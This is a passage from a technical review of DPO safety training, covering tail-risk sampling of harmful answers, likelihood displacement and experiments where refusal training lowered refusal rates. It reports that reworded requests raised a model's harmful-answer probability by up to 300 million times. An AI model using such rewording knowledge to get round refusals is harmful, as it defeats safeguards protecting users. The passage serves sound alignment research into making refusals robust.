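In the toy example, P represents these variants. Suppose again that training can adjust the three logits directly, which leaves P's logit unchanged. When the weight reaches 0.01 at β = 1, the probabilities are 0.979 for R, 0.005 for H and 0.016 for P. P started at a third of H's probability and is now more than three times as probable as H. At β = 0.1, H has fallen to 5.5 × 10⁻²¹ by the same point, and P only to 1.8 × 10⁻¹¹. Both probabilities are tiny, but the formula for the rejected text would understate the total probability of a harmful answer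 by a factor of about 3 billion.

P falls here only because R gains so much. The loss doesn't require R to gain, and it has no term for P. *Improving LLM Safety Alignment with Dual-Objective Optimization* (2025) identifies the missing term as a limitation of DPO for safety training. Pipano and colleagues show that the DPO loss follows from the usual RLHF objective, but also from an altered objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the data set. The two objectives can have very different optimal models, and a low DPO loss doesn't show which of them the trained model resembles. If the two responses in a pair lose probability overall, as *Rethinking DPO* (2025) observes, responses outside the pair must gain it.

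In a real network, P's logit moves too, because all responses share the same parameters. A step that makes one set of harmful instructions less probable will often do the same to a close paraphrase. Safety training depends on this effect because developers can include only a few thousand examples and need it to extend to harmful responses they didn't include. But the margin on the training pair does not measure how far the effect has spread.

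### Later tokens may hardly change

DPO's loss depends on a response's total log-probability, not on how that total is divided among its tokens. Suppose a harmful answer has a log-probability of −70, with −10 from the first five tokens and −60 from the rest, and training lowers the total by 50 nats. If the whole reduction falls on those five tokens, their log-probability drops to −60 and the rest stays at −60. The full answer is now e⁵⁰ times less probable, but a model that has already written the first five tokens is as likely as before to write the rest.

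*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (Lyu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) argues that both supervised fine-tuning and DPO tend towards this outcome. Even before training, once a response has begun as a refusal or a harmful answer, the model predicts the following tokens with some confidence. Confident predictions produce small gradients. The derivative of a token's log-probability with respect to its own logit is fifty times smaller at a probability of 0.99 than at 0.5. The largest updates therefore fall on the first few tokens, where the model could still either refuse or answer.

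From this they prove that, after training, the next-token probabilities at later positions remain close to the original model's. The proof assumes that those tokens have probabilities near 1. Lyu and colleagues checked this assumption on two Llama models, using 256 harmful instructions, each with a refusal and a harmful response. The average probability rose sharply after the first few tokens but levelled off at around 0.5. They say this supports a softer version of the assumption, but at 0.5 their bound on the gradient is so loose that any set of token probabilities satisfies it. The theorem also restricts the learning rate so that the model cannot change much in total. The theorem therefore makes the concentration plausible but does not show how strong it is in an ordinary DPO run.

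*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Early tokens are part of the context for every later prediction, so the parameters behind them receive gradient from many terms of the loss, while later tokens receive a weaker signal. This explanation applies to supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and DPO, which suggests that the concentration on early tokens comes from training on text in general rather than from DPO in particular.

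An unchanged continuation does not make the rejected text more frequent in ordinary use, because the model must still produce the improbable opening first. But a harmful answer with a different opening that the training pairs never covered can lead into the same content, which has kept most of its probability.

### How often tuned models still give harmful answers

Researchers can estimate the total probability of harmful answers by sampling many answers and counting the harmful ones. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Unlearning and Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) argued for judging models by their distribution of outputs instead of by one answer per prompt. Angell, Singhal and colleagues did this for five safety-trained open-weight models in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026). They used 313 harmful requests from the StrongREJECT benchmark, without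 any special wording to get round refusals. For each request, they generated one answer by always choosing the most probable next token, then sampled 10,000 answers from the model's ordinary probabilities. A second language model judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
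| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

A harmful answer often keeps a small probability even when the model's most likely response is a refusal. Testing only one answer can also miss differences between models. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B had the same score after one answer but differed by ten percentage points after 10,000.

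Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes, and these could inflate the last column considerably. If a judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of the requests even if the model never gave a harmful one. The error rate must be lower than that for Olmo-3-7B's answers, because a rate of about 2 in 100,000 would be enough to produce that model's whole 17.9%.

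The rates also depend heavily on wording. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, and estimated the probability of a harmful answer to every version. For one request, Phi-4's estimated probability was 5 × 10⁻¹² in the original wording and 1.5 × 10⁻³ in the worst paraphrase, about 300 million times higher. Picking the worst of 25 exaggerates the typical effect, and an estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² is too small to check by counting harmful answers. But shifts of several orders of magnitude were common, so a model's rate on one prompt is a poor predictor of its rate when the same request is reworded. Estimates over many prompts were more useful, and those from 30% of the paraphrases reliably predicted the worst rates among the remaining 70%.

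Small rates matter because people use these models so much. A probability of 10⁻⁶ per answer gives about 1,000 harmful outputs in 10⁹ samples. At a million samples a day, it gives one a day on average, as Angell and colleagues calculate, although the chance of at least one on any given day is only 63%. These figures assume that every sample answers a request to which the rate applies. If only one query in 1,000 asks for something harmful, a billion queries contain a million such requests, and the expected number of harmful outputs drops from 1,000 to one. In the toy example with a weight of 0.01, a billion samples would contain about 5 million copies of H at β = 1 and almost certainly none at β = 0.1.

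Ordinary testing cannot detect rates this low. If 10,000 samples contain no harmful answer, that rules out only rates above about 3 × 10⁻⁴ with 95% confidence. A rate just below that would still produce nearly 300,000 harmful outputs in a billion samples. This limit applies even to the 82% of requests for which Olmo-3-7B gave no harmful answer. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) treats rates between 10⁻⁵ and 10⁻⁹ as impractical to measure by plain sampling and develops indirect estimates instead. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) also estimates rare behaviour, in ten open-weight models and two frontier models, but it tests the frontier models for excessive output rather than harmful text.

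None of these experiments measured how the probability of harmful answers changes as DPO raises the probability of a refusal relative to that of a harmful response. *Gradient-Gated DPO* and Sasaki and Sato report log-probabilities for exact texts in general preference data. The rates from Angell and colleagues are for finished models and do not separate the effect of DPO from that of other training. Those models were also fairly small and answered single questions without extended reasoning, so their rates may not carry over to frontier systems.

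Researchers could test this directly with existing methods. They could save checkpoints throughout DPO training on refusal pairs, sample thousands of answers from each checkpoint to harmful requests absent from the training data, and compare the share of harmful answers with the average margin. Repeating the run at several values of β would show whether a smaller β reduces the probability of all harmful answers nearly as sharply as it reduces the probability of the exact rejected responses.

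## Why can the chosen response become less likely as well?

In the toy example, model B has a lower loss than the reference model even though the probability of the refusal R has dropped from 0.6 to 0.3. Razin and colleagues call this likelihood displacement. By their definition, it occurs on a data set if training lowers both the preference loss and the average of log π(y_w | x) over the pairs. It occurs for a single pair if log π(y_w | x) falls for that pair. One example is the Pythia-410M run in *Gradient-Gated DPO*, where chosen responses lost 11.90 nats.

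If 99 chosen responses gain 1 nat of log-probability each and one loses 199, the average falls by 1 nat, so the data set shows displacement even though almost every chosen response became more likely. The definition also applies to exact texts, so the probability a chosen refusal loses may go to a refusal with different wording. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign if the responses that gain probability are as good as the chosen one, and catastrophic if they are substantially worse.

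### The loss permits it

Both models below have separated R from H by 20 nats, at β = 0.1.

| | R (chosen) | H (rejected) | P (absent) | h | m | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.90 | 9.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.10 | 20 | 2 | 0.127 |
| Model D | 0.01 | 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.99 | 20 | 2 | 0.127 |

Model C refuses 90% of the time, and model D refuses 1% of the time. Model D is the result of dividing model C's probabilities for R and H by 90 and adding the probability this frees to P. The division lowers both log-probabilities by the same amount, so neither the gap between them nor the loss changes.

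Kim, Bai and colleagues prove the general version in *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025). A model that minimizes the DPO loss still minimizes it if we multiply the probabilities of all responses in the data for a prompt by a common factor and spread the remaining probability over responses outside the data in any way, as long as some probability remains. Training to a lower loss doesn't prevent R from becoming unlikely, because its probability can be arbitrarily close to zero at any gap.

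### Does the optimum require it?

Some researchers go further and argue that the chosen response ought to lose probability. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, start from the implicit reward, averaged over responses that the reference model produces:

average of β · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] over y from π_ref = −β · KL(π_ref ‖ π).

This KL divergence takes the two models in the opposite order from the one in the RLHF objective, but it is also zero only when the models agree and positive otherwise. So any change that training makes to the model makes the average implicit reward of the reference model's own responses negative.

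The average can fall even when some responses become more likely, so the identity alone doesn't show that the chosen responses become less likely. In model A, R gained 0.29 nats while H and P each lost 0.71. Weighted by the reference probabilities, the average change is −0.11 nats, as the identity requires, yet the refusal became more likely. The argument also depends on the chosen responses being typical of what the reference model writes. Developers often make this roughly true by fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses before DPO starts. The average over chosen responses should then be close to the average in the formula, which has to fall.

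Their experiment, which trained Pythia-2.8B on summaries of Reddit posts, fits this. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, the implicit rewards of both chosen and rejected responses fell while the margin between them grew. Without it, the average implicit reward showed little trend, and the reward of the chosen responses stayed above zero. But supervised fine-tuning can't be the whole cause, because Razin and colleagues also found displacement in base models that hadn't been fine-tuned this way. The identity also holds for any other training that changes the model, including RLHF.

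A small extension shows what the identity does imply when developers sample both responses of each pair independently from the reference model. The chosen and rejected log-ratios then average −KL(π_ref ‖ π) between them, and they differ by the average gap. So on new pairs of this kind

average change in log π(y_w) = (average gap)/2 − KL(π_ref ‖ π).

With an average gap of 20 nats, the chosen responses lose log-probability only if the divergence exceeds 10 nats. Whether it does depends on how training reached that gap.

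The other argument from the optimum concerns the penalty. Pipano and colleagues showed that the DPO loss also follows from an altered objective whose penalty covers only the responses in the data. They use this to prove that the chosen response can lose probability at the optimum, and they credit an earlier version of that result, for DPO alone, to Asadi and colleagues (2025). With the KL penalty, the altered objective is

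(average reward) − β · Σ π(y) · log[π(y)/π_ref(y)],

where the sum runs only over responses in the data. Let r_out be the highest reward of any response outside the data. If the optimum gives that response some probability, moving a little more to it from a response y in the data must gain nothing, so

r(y) − β · (log[π(y)/π_ref(y)] + 1) = r_out.

Solving for the probability gives

π(y) = π_ref(y) · e^((r(y) − r_out)/β − 1).

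Subtracting the first equation for y_l from the one for y_w removes r_out and leaves a reward difference of βh, as in the original derivation, so both objectives lead to the same loss. But if some outside response is at least as good as y, then r(y) − r_out is at most zero, and the probability of y is at most 1/e, or about 37%, of its reference probability. This applies to the chosen response as well as the rejected one.

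The factor 1/e comes from the penalty, to which each response contributes an amount proportional to t · log t, where t = π(y)/π_ref(y). This amount is negative for t between 0 and 1 and lowest at t = 1/e. In the full KL divergence, the positive terms from responses that gain probability outweigh these negative terms. The altered objective leaves those responses out, so making a response in the data less likely lowers the penalty until t reaches 1/e.

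Pipano and colleagues call the assumption about outside responses mild, because the data usually contain only two responses per prompt. The assumption fails for R in the toy example, where R has a reward of 0.1 and the only outside response, P, has a reward of 0. The altered optimum leaves R at exactly 0.6, lowers H to 0.110 and raises P to 0.290. If P were instead a second refusal, worded differently but just as good as R, the assumption would hold, and the optimum would put R at 0.221, H at 0.041 and P at 0.739. R would lose nearly two thirds of its probability, but the two refusals together would rise from 0.7 to 0.96.

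So the displacement in this lemma is harmless, since the freed probability goes to the best response outside the data. DPO can't find that response, because it appears in none of the labels. The altered optimum is one of the many minimizers that Kim and colleagues describe, and the lemma gives no reason to expect training to reach it rather than the original optimum. Pipano and colleagues use the result mainly to motivate a penalty whose lowest point isn't below the reference probability.

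### One pair with separate logits

If the loss allows both model C and model D, the path of training decides between them. In the toy example with three separately adjustable logits, each step adds to R's logit and subtracts the same amount from H's. The log-probability of R then grows at the rate

β · σ(−m) · (1 − π(R) + π(H)).

The last factor is positive unless R has all the probability, so R's probability can never fall. The factor starts at 1 − 0.6 + 0.3 = 0.7. By the time the gap reaches 20 nats, R's logit has risen by 10 and H's has dropped by 10, which puts R's probability above 0.9999. Training ends at a better model than either C or D.

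So a loss that permits displacement doesn't by itself produce it. Razin and colleagues prove the corresponding result for a language model trained on one pair of one-token responses, showing that the chosen token cannot lose probability if training adjusts only the final layer and leaves the model's internal representation of the prompt fixed. Displacement therefore requires responses that share more parameters than these do, or other pairs in the training data.

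In *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024) look for the cause in the DPO loss. They differentiate it with respect to two probability ratios, x₁ = π(y_w)/π_ref(y_w) and x₂ = π(y_l)/π_ref(y_l). In magnitude, the derivative with respect to x₁ is x₂/x₁ times the derivative with respect to x₂, so it is the smaller of the two once training has made x₁ larger than x₂. They conclude that DPO lowers the probability of the rejected response faster than it raises that of the chosen one.

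The problem, as with the supposedly exploding gradients, is that training doesn't adjust probabilities directly. In the toy example with separate logits, R has probability 0.778 and H has 0.143 when the gap reaches 1 nat. Feng and colleagues' ratio is then 0.37, but in the next small step R gains 0.284 for every 0.234 that H loses. Their derivative for the chosen response also always pushes its probability up, so at most it could explain a slow rise. They add informally that when two responses are very similar, the downward push on one partly cancels the upward push on the other, which is closer to what happens in a real network.

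### When the responses share parameters

Write g_w for the gradient of log π(y_w) with respect to the parameters, and g_l for that of log π(y_l). DPO moves the parameters in the direction g_w − g_l, so for a single pair log π(y_w) changes at the rate

β · σ(−m) · (‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l).

*Stable Preference Optimization for LLMs* (Jian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) shows that one small step makes the chosen response less likely when g_w · g_l exceeds ‖g_w‖², where g_w and g_l are the gradients of log π(y_w) and log π(y_l). For example, if g_w = (1, 0) and g_l = (2, 1), the step goes in the direction g_w − g_l = (−1, −1). This changes log π(y_w) by −1 and log π(y_l) by −3, in units of the step size. Both responses become less likely, but the gap between their log-probabilities widens by 2.

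The chosen response becomes less likely only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected response's gradient is longer. If the gradients were identical, they would cancel and neither response's likelihood would change. The example weight multiplies the whole expression, so it can slow the fall but not reverse it.

This suggests another explanation for the result with supervised fine-tuning. Confident predictions have small errors and therefore small gradients. Fine-tuning on the chosen responses makes their tokens more probable, which should shorten g_w relative to g_l. The g_w term then raises the chosen response's likelihood by less, so it offsets less of any decrease caused by lowering the rejected response's likelihood.

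Jian and colleagues tracked this condition while training Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct, a small chat model. The log-probability of the chosen responses rose slowly, then fell, while that of the rejected responses fell throughout. The quantity ‖g_w‖² − g_w · g_l went from positive to negative, as the formula predicts. Yan and colleagues' small network showed the same pattern.

Jian and colleagues also claim that DPO always increases the chosen response's probability minus the rejected one's. Their inequality has the wrong direction when g_w · g_l is positive, which is the case that matters here. For one pair and a small enough step, DPO does widen the gap between the log-probabilities, but the difference between the probabilities can shrink. R's probability exceeds H's by 0.300 in the reference model but by only 0.245 in model B.

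### Output vectors and hidden vectors

We can't tell from the gradient condition which pairs will meet it. Razin and colleagues studied this question by looking at how a language model computes its logits. The network turns the prompt and the tokens so far into a hidden vector v. Each token z in the vocabulary has an unembedding vector u_z, and its logit is the inner product u_z · v. Their analysis treats each hidden vector as if training could adjust it directly, which leaves out how the rest of the network produces it.

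Take one pair with one-token responses. Training moves v in the direction u_w − u_l, where u_w and u_l are the output vectors of the chosen and rejected tokens. Their formula for the growth of log π(y_w) simplifies to β · σ(−m) times

‖v‖² · (1 − π(y_w) + π(y_l)) + (u_w − ū) · (u_w − u_l),

where ū is the average of all output vectors, weighted by the tokens' current probabilities. The first term comes from changes to the output vectors and contains the same factor as the example with separate logits, so it is never negative. The second comes from the movement of v, and it can be negative.

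For the toy example, let R, H and P be single tokens with these vectors:

- hidden vector v = (0, 1);
- output vectors u_R = (2, 1.792), u_H = (0, 1.099) and u_P = (14, 0).

The logits are 1.792, 1.099 and 0, which give the usual probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The first term is 0.7 and the second is −0.93, so the refusal's probability falls at a relative rate of 0.23. The probability of H falls much faster, at 6.7, while that of P rises at 21.5. This happens because u_R and u_H differ mainly in their first number. Training moves v in that direction, and P has by far the largest first number of the three. With so few tokens, the effect requires an extreme vector for P.

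Razin and colleagues explain that an opposite answer can become more likely because output vectors tend to encode meaning. If the chosen token is "No" and the rejected one is "Never", subtracting one vector from the other removes much of the negation they share. Training then moves the hidden vector in a direction that may have little to do with saying no. The researchers observed displacement even when they trained an 8-billion-parameter model on a single prompt with one-token responses, so displacement doesn't require a small model or a large set of conflicting pairs.

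Longer responses bring in many hidden vectors, one for each token that the model predicts. Let S_w be the sum of the hidden vectors along the chosen response and S_l the sum along the rejected one. The centered hidden embedding similarity, or CHES score, is

CHES = S_w · S_l − ‖S_w‖².

The first term is large when the two sums are long and point in the same direction. The second term subtracts the chosen response's similarity to itself. For example, if S_w = (3, 0), a rejected sum of (5, 2) gives 15 − 9 = 6, while (1, 4) gives 3 − 9 = −6. A higher score predicts more displacement. The formula is the gradient condition with summed hidden vectors in place of gradients, so again identical responses score 0, and the score can be positive only if the rejected sum is longer than the chosen sum.

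The score simplifies the theorem behind it. In the theorem, each pair of positions has a coefficient between −2 and 2, which is the inner product of the model's prediction errors at those positions. Razin and colleagues found that these coefficients were mostly positive in the models and data sets they examined, and set them all to 1. The score can therefore be computed in one pass through the data, without gradients. But it also gives full weight to tokens that the model already predicts with near certainty, even though they produce almost no gradient.

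The lengths of the two responses also affect the score. For Llama-3-8B on UltraFeedback, a general preference data set, more than 99% of the inner products between hidden vectors were positive, so the score tends to rise with each extra token in the rejected response and fall with each extra token in the chosen one. If the chosen response is a one-sentence refusal and the rejected one is a page of harmful instructions, the pair could get a high score just because of the difference in length. Razin and colleagues therefore also defined a version that replaces each sum with an average, which they used to filter safety data.

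### Shared wording

Displacement seems likely when the two responses use mostly the same words, and Pal and colleagues (2024) produced it with such pairs in controlled settings. Suppose the chosen summary has a meeting "on Monday at noon" and the rejected one has it "on Tuesday at noon". The text before the day is identical in both, so the chosen response's upward effect on its probability and the rejected response's downward effect cancel exactly. After the day, training raises the probability of "at noon" following "Monday" and lowers it following "Tuesday".

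If the model gives "at" a probability of 0.9 after "Monday" in the chosen summary and 0.5 after "Tuesday" in the rejected one, the upward push is scaled by an error of 0.1 and the downward push by an error of 0.5. The hidden vectors in the two contexts are probably close, so each push affects the probability of "at" in both. The downward push can therefore outweigh the upward one and make "at" less likely in the chosen summary too, even though "at noon" is correct.

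Counting shared words is still a poor way to find the harmful pairs. Razin and colleagues ranked ordinary preference data by edit distance (the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other) and by CHES. Only the CHES ranking predicted displacement.

### The squeezing effect

Yi Ren and Danica Sutherland proposed a different mechanism in 2024, the squeezing effect. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (Ren, 2025) attributes it to badly applied gradient ascent (steps that lower a response's probability). *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) restates the result for a model with fixed hidden vectors, where pushing down one token lowers its probability and always raises that of the likeliest other token.

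With separate logits, a downward step of size η lowers the rejected token's logit by η · (1 − π(y_l)) and raises every other token's logit by η times that token's own probability. The most likely of these other tokens therefore gets the largest increase. Suppose R has a probability of 0.1, H of 0.01 and P of 0.89, and a step only pushes H down. Per unit of η, the log-probability of H falls by 1.78, that of R falls by 0.69, and that of P rises by 0.10. R becomes less likely because its logit rises much less than P's.

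But DPO also pushes R up, which in this example adds 1.60 to R's log-probability, for a total change of +0.91 (1 − 0.1 + 0.01). Part of the downward push changes every logit in proportion to its probability. The upward push includes the same changes with the opposite sign, so they cancel. On this basis, Razin and colleagues object that squeezing cannot cause displacement in the setting where Ren and Sutherland derived it.

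Luo and colleagues' toy demonstration has the same limitation. They trained a three-class classifier on class 0, then trained it to lower the probability of class 1. Classes 1 and 2 lost probability and only class 0 gained. But the second stage had no chosen class, so the experiment reproduces squeezing without showing that it would still happen if a chosen class were pushed up equally strongly.

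They also trace squeezing to the curvature of the loss. In their analysis, the residual is the vector of predicted probabilities minus the target, which is 1 for the labelled token and 0 for the rest. Ordinary training shrinks the residual, fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply. Training to lower a response's probability reverses this, so the residual grows fastest in those same directions. When they counteracted this growth with a modified optimizer on GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, the chosen responses became more likely and the probability of the model's most confident response stopped growing. This is consistent with their account, although changing the whole optimizer could also have worked for other reasons.

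Squeezing could still contribute in longer responses. The cancellation requires both pushes to act on the same next-token probabilities, which happens at the first token where the two responses differ. After that token, the responses have different contexts, so only the downward push acts at the later positions of the rejected response. There it raises the probability of the most likely token, and because the model's parameters are shared across contexts, this change can also affect similar contexts in the chosen response.

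*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), a study of models that take both images and text, attributes squeezing to pairs with an "easy negative", a rejected response that the model already gives a low probability. It argues that the example weight is often too large to suppress the downward push on this response. This is consistent with the weight starting at 0.5 however improbable the rejected response is.

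### Other pairs in the data

Training on many pairs adds further pushes. Razin and colleagues analyse these for one-token responses, assuming that no prompt appears twice. Consider a prompt x with chosen token y_w, and another pair with prompt x′, chosen token y_w′ and rejected token y_l′. The second pair's effect on log π(y_w | x) is proportional to the inner product of the two prompts' hidden vectors and to a coefficient made up as follows:

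- add 1 if y_w is also the chosen token of the other pair;
- subtract 1 if y_w is the rejected token of the other pair;
- add π(y_l′ | x) and subtract π(y_w′ | x).

In their measurements, the hidden vectors of different prompts nearly always had positive inner products, so a negative coefficient usually pushes the chosen response's likelihood down. The clearest case is contradictory training data. A data set might teach a model to refuse dangerous requests and also to stop refusing harmless ones, so the same opening words are chosen in some pairs and rejected in others. Training on each kind of pair would then counteract training on the other.

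Pairs can also interfere without contradicting each other. Suppose "No" is the chosen token for x, and another pair prefers "Yes" to "Sure". If the model's probabilities after x are 0.2 for "Yes" and 0.05 for "Sure", the coefficient is 0.05 − 0.2 = −0.15. Training on the second pair makes "Yes" more likely after x, and part of that added probability comes from "No".

Kim and colleagues instead compare a response's actual win rate in the data with the win rate predicted from the model's implicit rewards. A training step makes the response more likely if the actual rate is higher and less likely if the predicted rate is higher. For example, a response that won two of three comparisons would lose probability if its predicted win rate were 80%. The decrease corrects the model's overestimate of the response, so it is not a fault.

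Most chosen responses appear in only one comparison, though, and win it. Their actual win rate is 1 and the model's estimate is always below 1, so the theorem predicts that they never fall. It reaches this conclusion by treating the implicit reward of each response as separately adjustable. (It even implies that responses outside the data keep exactly the same probability, which can't be right in general, because probabilities have to add up to 1.)

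Kim and colleagues tested the prediction and found cases where it fails. After one step on a single pair, the chosen response became more likely and the rejected one less likely, while unrelated responses hardly changed. However, a response similar in meaning to the chosen one also became more likely, which the theorem does not predict. After one step on a batch of pairs, many chosen responses became less likely. The researchers attribute this to correlations in meaning between responses, which cause the update for one response to affect others.

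### Where the explanations conflict

Under all the explanations based on training, a pair in isolation, with nothing shared, would behave as intended. They differ on whether one pair is enough to cause displacement in a real network. Kim and colleagues saw no displacement with one pair, but they took only one training step. Razin and colleagues trained on one prompt for many steps and measured the largest fall in the chosen response's likelihood along the way. In Jian and colleagues' run, the likelihood rose early and declined later, which suggests that both results can be right, since a single-step test would miss displacement that develops later.

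They also make different predictions about which responses gain probability. According to the squeezing account, the response that is already most likely should gain, and Jian and colleagues reach the same conclusion for DPO as a whole. They tested it on the question "11 × 12 = ?", with five correct responses as chosen and five incorrect ones as rejected. The model's most likely response, which was in neither set, gained probability during training. But the chosen responses gained too, so the experiment does not show where probability goes when chosen responses become less likely.

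In Razin and colleagues' theory, a token's log-probability rises more when its output vector aligns better with u_w − u_l, whatever its starting probability. In the toy example with output vectors, P gained the most even though it was the least likely of the three. The two predictions can still overlap in practice, because the same rise in log-probability adds more probability to a token that was already likely. Researchers could distinguish them by ranking all tokens at the start of training, once by probability and once by alignment, and checking which ranking better predicts the gains.

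## Where does the lost probability go, and when does that weaken refusals?

Displacement can be benign or catastrophic depending on which other responses gain probability, and the log-probability of the chosen response does not measure that. In model B, R fell from 0.6 to 0.3 and P rose from 0.1 to 0.645. Because P is a harmful answer, the model now refuses half as often. If P were instead a refusal in different words, refusals would have risen from 70% to 94.5%.

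### One prompt and one-word answers

Razin and colleagues first looked at one-token answers, whose meaning is easy to classify. They took the 1,000 statements in the Persona data set that test for a belief that the ends justify the means, and asked models whether they would say each one. They fine-tuned OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B for one epoch to answer with words such as "No", "Never" or "Maybe" when a statement expressed that belief, and "Yes" or "Sure" when it did not. Then they ran DPO for 100 steps on a single random prompt at β = 0.1, with one word as the chosen response and another as the rejected one. They repeated this with ten prompts and kept only the runs in which the loss fell throughout, to rule out unstable training as the cause.

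| Model | Chosen | Rejected | Largest fall in the chosen word's probability | Notable gainers with a different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes | No | 0.96 to 0.27 | none |
| OLMo-1B | No | Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | Yes |
| Gemma-2B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.77 | none |
| Gemma-2B | No | Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | yes, Yeah |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes | No | 0.99 to 0.03 | none |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure | Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Maybe, No, Never |

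The largest fall in probability, in Llama-3-8B, was benign because nearly all the probability that "Yes" lost went to "yes" in lower case or with a space in front, which the model treats as separate tokens. Words with a different meaning gained probability only when the chosen and rejected words were similar. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", its probability of "Yes" rose by an average of 0.40 within five steps. The theory of output vectors predicts this kind of result.

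The surge in "Yes" didn't last. By step 25, " no" and " No" with a leading space had together gained 0.99 in probability, which left almost nothing for "Yes". In the other two models, words with a different meaning were among the three largest gainers in only a few runs at step 5, and in none at step 25. Each fall in the table is the largest between any two steps, so the higher value may not be the starting one. The probability of "Sure" was 0.86 higher at the end of training than at the start, so it doesn't meet the definition of displacement, which requires a lower value at the end.

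A temporary surge can still matter. Developers usually train on each pair once, rather than on one pair for 100 steps, so training may stop during such a surge.

### Which pairs lose the most

Razin and colleagues tested whether their CHES score, which uses the model's hidden vectors to measure how similar a pair's two responses are, could identify risky pairs before training. They ranked pairs from two general preference data sets, UltraFeedback and AlpacaFarm, by score and took five subsets of 512 pairs each, from the lowest scores to the highest. They then trained a fresh copy of each model on each subset for one epoch and measured the average change in the log-probability of that subset's chosen responses.

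On UltraFeedback, ranking the subsets by CHES score gave exactly the same order as ranking them by displacement for every model. Chosen responses became much less probable in the subsets with the highest scores and somewhat more probable in those with the lowest.

The researchers repeated the test with two simpler measures, edit distance and the inner product of the two responses' last hidden vectors. Neither predicted displacement. The chosen responses became more likely in almost all of those subsets, and the few decreases in likelihood were small. This suggests that displacement in ordinary data comes mainly from a minority of pairs, at least with the low learning rate they used.

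The score also depends on the lengths of the two responses, which may explain part of its success. In one low-scoring pair, the chosen response was a 508-token recipe and the rejected one was a 16-token placeholder. A long chosen response has more tokens whose log-probabilities can rise, which inflates the gain. The comparison did not include a ranking by length alone, so it doesn't show how much the hidden vectors add. It measured only how much probability the chosen responses lost, not which responses gained it.

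### Training a model to refuse

The most important experiment on where the lost probability goes is the one on refusals. Razin and colleagues took two chat models that already refused most unsafe requests, Gemma-2B-IT and Llama-3-8B-Instruct, and tried to make them refuse more. The requests came from SORRY-Bench, a benchmark of unsafe prompts. They removed a few unsuitable prompts and split the remaining 435, using 85% (about 370) for training and the rest for testing.

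Each model generated two responses to every prompt, and a judge model labelled each response as a refusal or a non-refusal. If only one was a refusal, it became the preferred response. Otherwise, a general reward model chose the preferred response. Each model was then trained with DPO for one epoch at β = 0.1.

| Model | Refusal rate before DPO | Refusal rate after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2B-IT | 80.5% | 54.8% |
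| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 74.4% | 33.4% |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from about three quarters to one third, although the training was meant only to make it refuse. Refusal rates on the test prompts fell by similar amounts.

However, most of the data did not teach the models to refuse, because they were already fairly safe and both responses were refusals for over 70% of the prompts. One prompt asked for an email recruiting retired women into a pyramid scheme. Both of Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses declined in a sentence and then offered other help in identical words, but after DPO the model wrote the email.

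The toy example shows how this can happen if H is instead a second refusal that the reward model scored lower than R, while P is still harmful. The reference model then refuses 90% of the time. Model B refuses only 35.5% of the time, yet its loss is lower. Lowering H's probability now directly reduces refusals, and the loss doesn't penalize the rise in P. Even if training works as intended, a pair of refusals mostly teaches the model which wording to use.

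Razin and colleagues trained separately on pairs with two refusals and on pairs with two non-refusals to check which kind weakened refusals. Refusal rates dropped in both cases. The drop from the refusal pairs fits their explanation well. The drop from the non-refusal pairs is harder to explain, because if two harmful answers lose probability to responses with the opposite meaning, the model should refuse more often. Some of the drop may therefore come from a more general tendency of fine-tuning to weaken refusals. Razin and colleagues cite earlier studies in which supervised fine-tuning on seemingly harmless data had this effect.

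The training settings probably made the effect larger. Razin and colleagues tried five learning rates and used the largest that still lowered the loss, which was 50 times the rate in their other experiments. A developer who watched only the loss could easily make the same choice, though sampling answers to dangerous requests would reveal the problem.

### Three ways to prevent it

Razin and colleagues compared three remedies:

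- training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalized CHES scores, a version of the score that reduces the effect of length;
- adding an SFT term to the loss, which directly raises the probability of the chosen response;
- replacing the models' own responses with "gold" pairs from SORRY-Bench, in which people had labelled one response as a refusal and the other as a non-refusal.

| Training | Change in log π(y_w), Gemma-2B-IT | Change in log π(y_w), Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Effect on refusals |
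|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, all pairs | −59.2 | −48.1 | large drop |
| DPO, filtered pairs | −45.7 | −27.7 | larger increase than with the SFT term |
| DPO with an SFT term | +20.2 | +28.6 | no drop |
| DPO, gold pairs | +54.6 | +24.9 | no drop |

Displacement still occurred after filtering. In the filtered run on Llama-3-8B-Instruct, the log-probability of chosen responses fell by 27.7 nats on average, enough to divide a probability by about a trillion, yet the model refused more often. The lost probability must have gone largely to other refusals. With the SFT term, the log-probability of chosen responses rose by 28.6 nats, but refusals improved less than with filtering. The log-probability of the chosen response is therefore a poor guide to safety, even when we compare runs of the same model.

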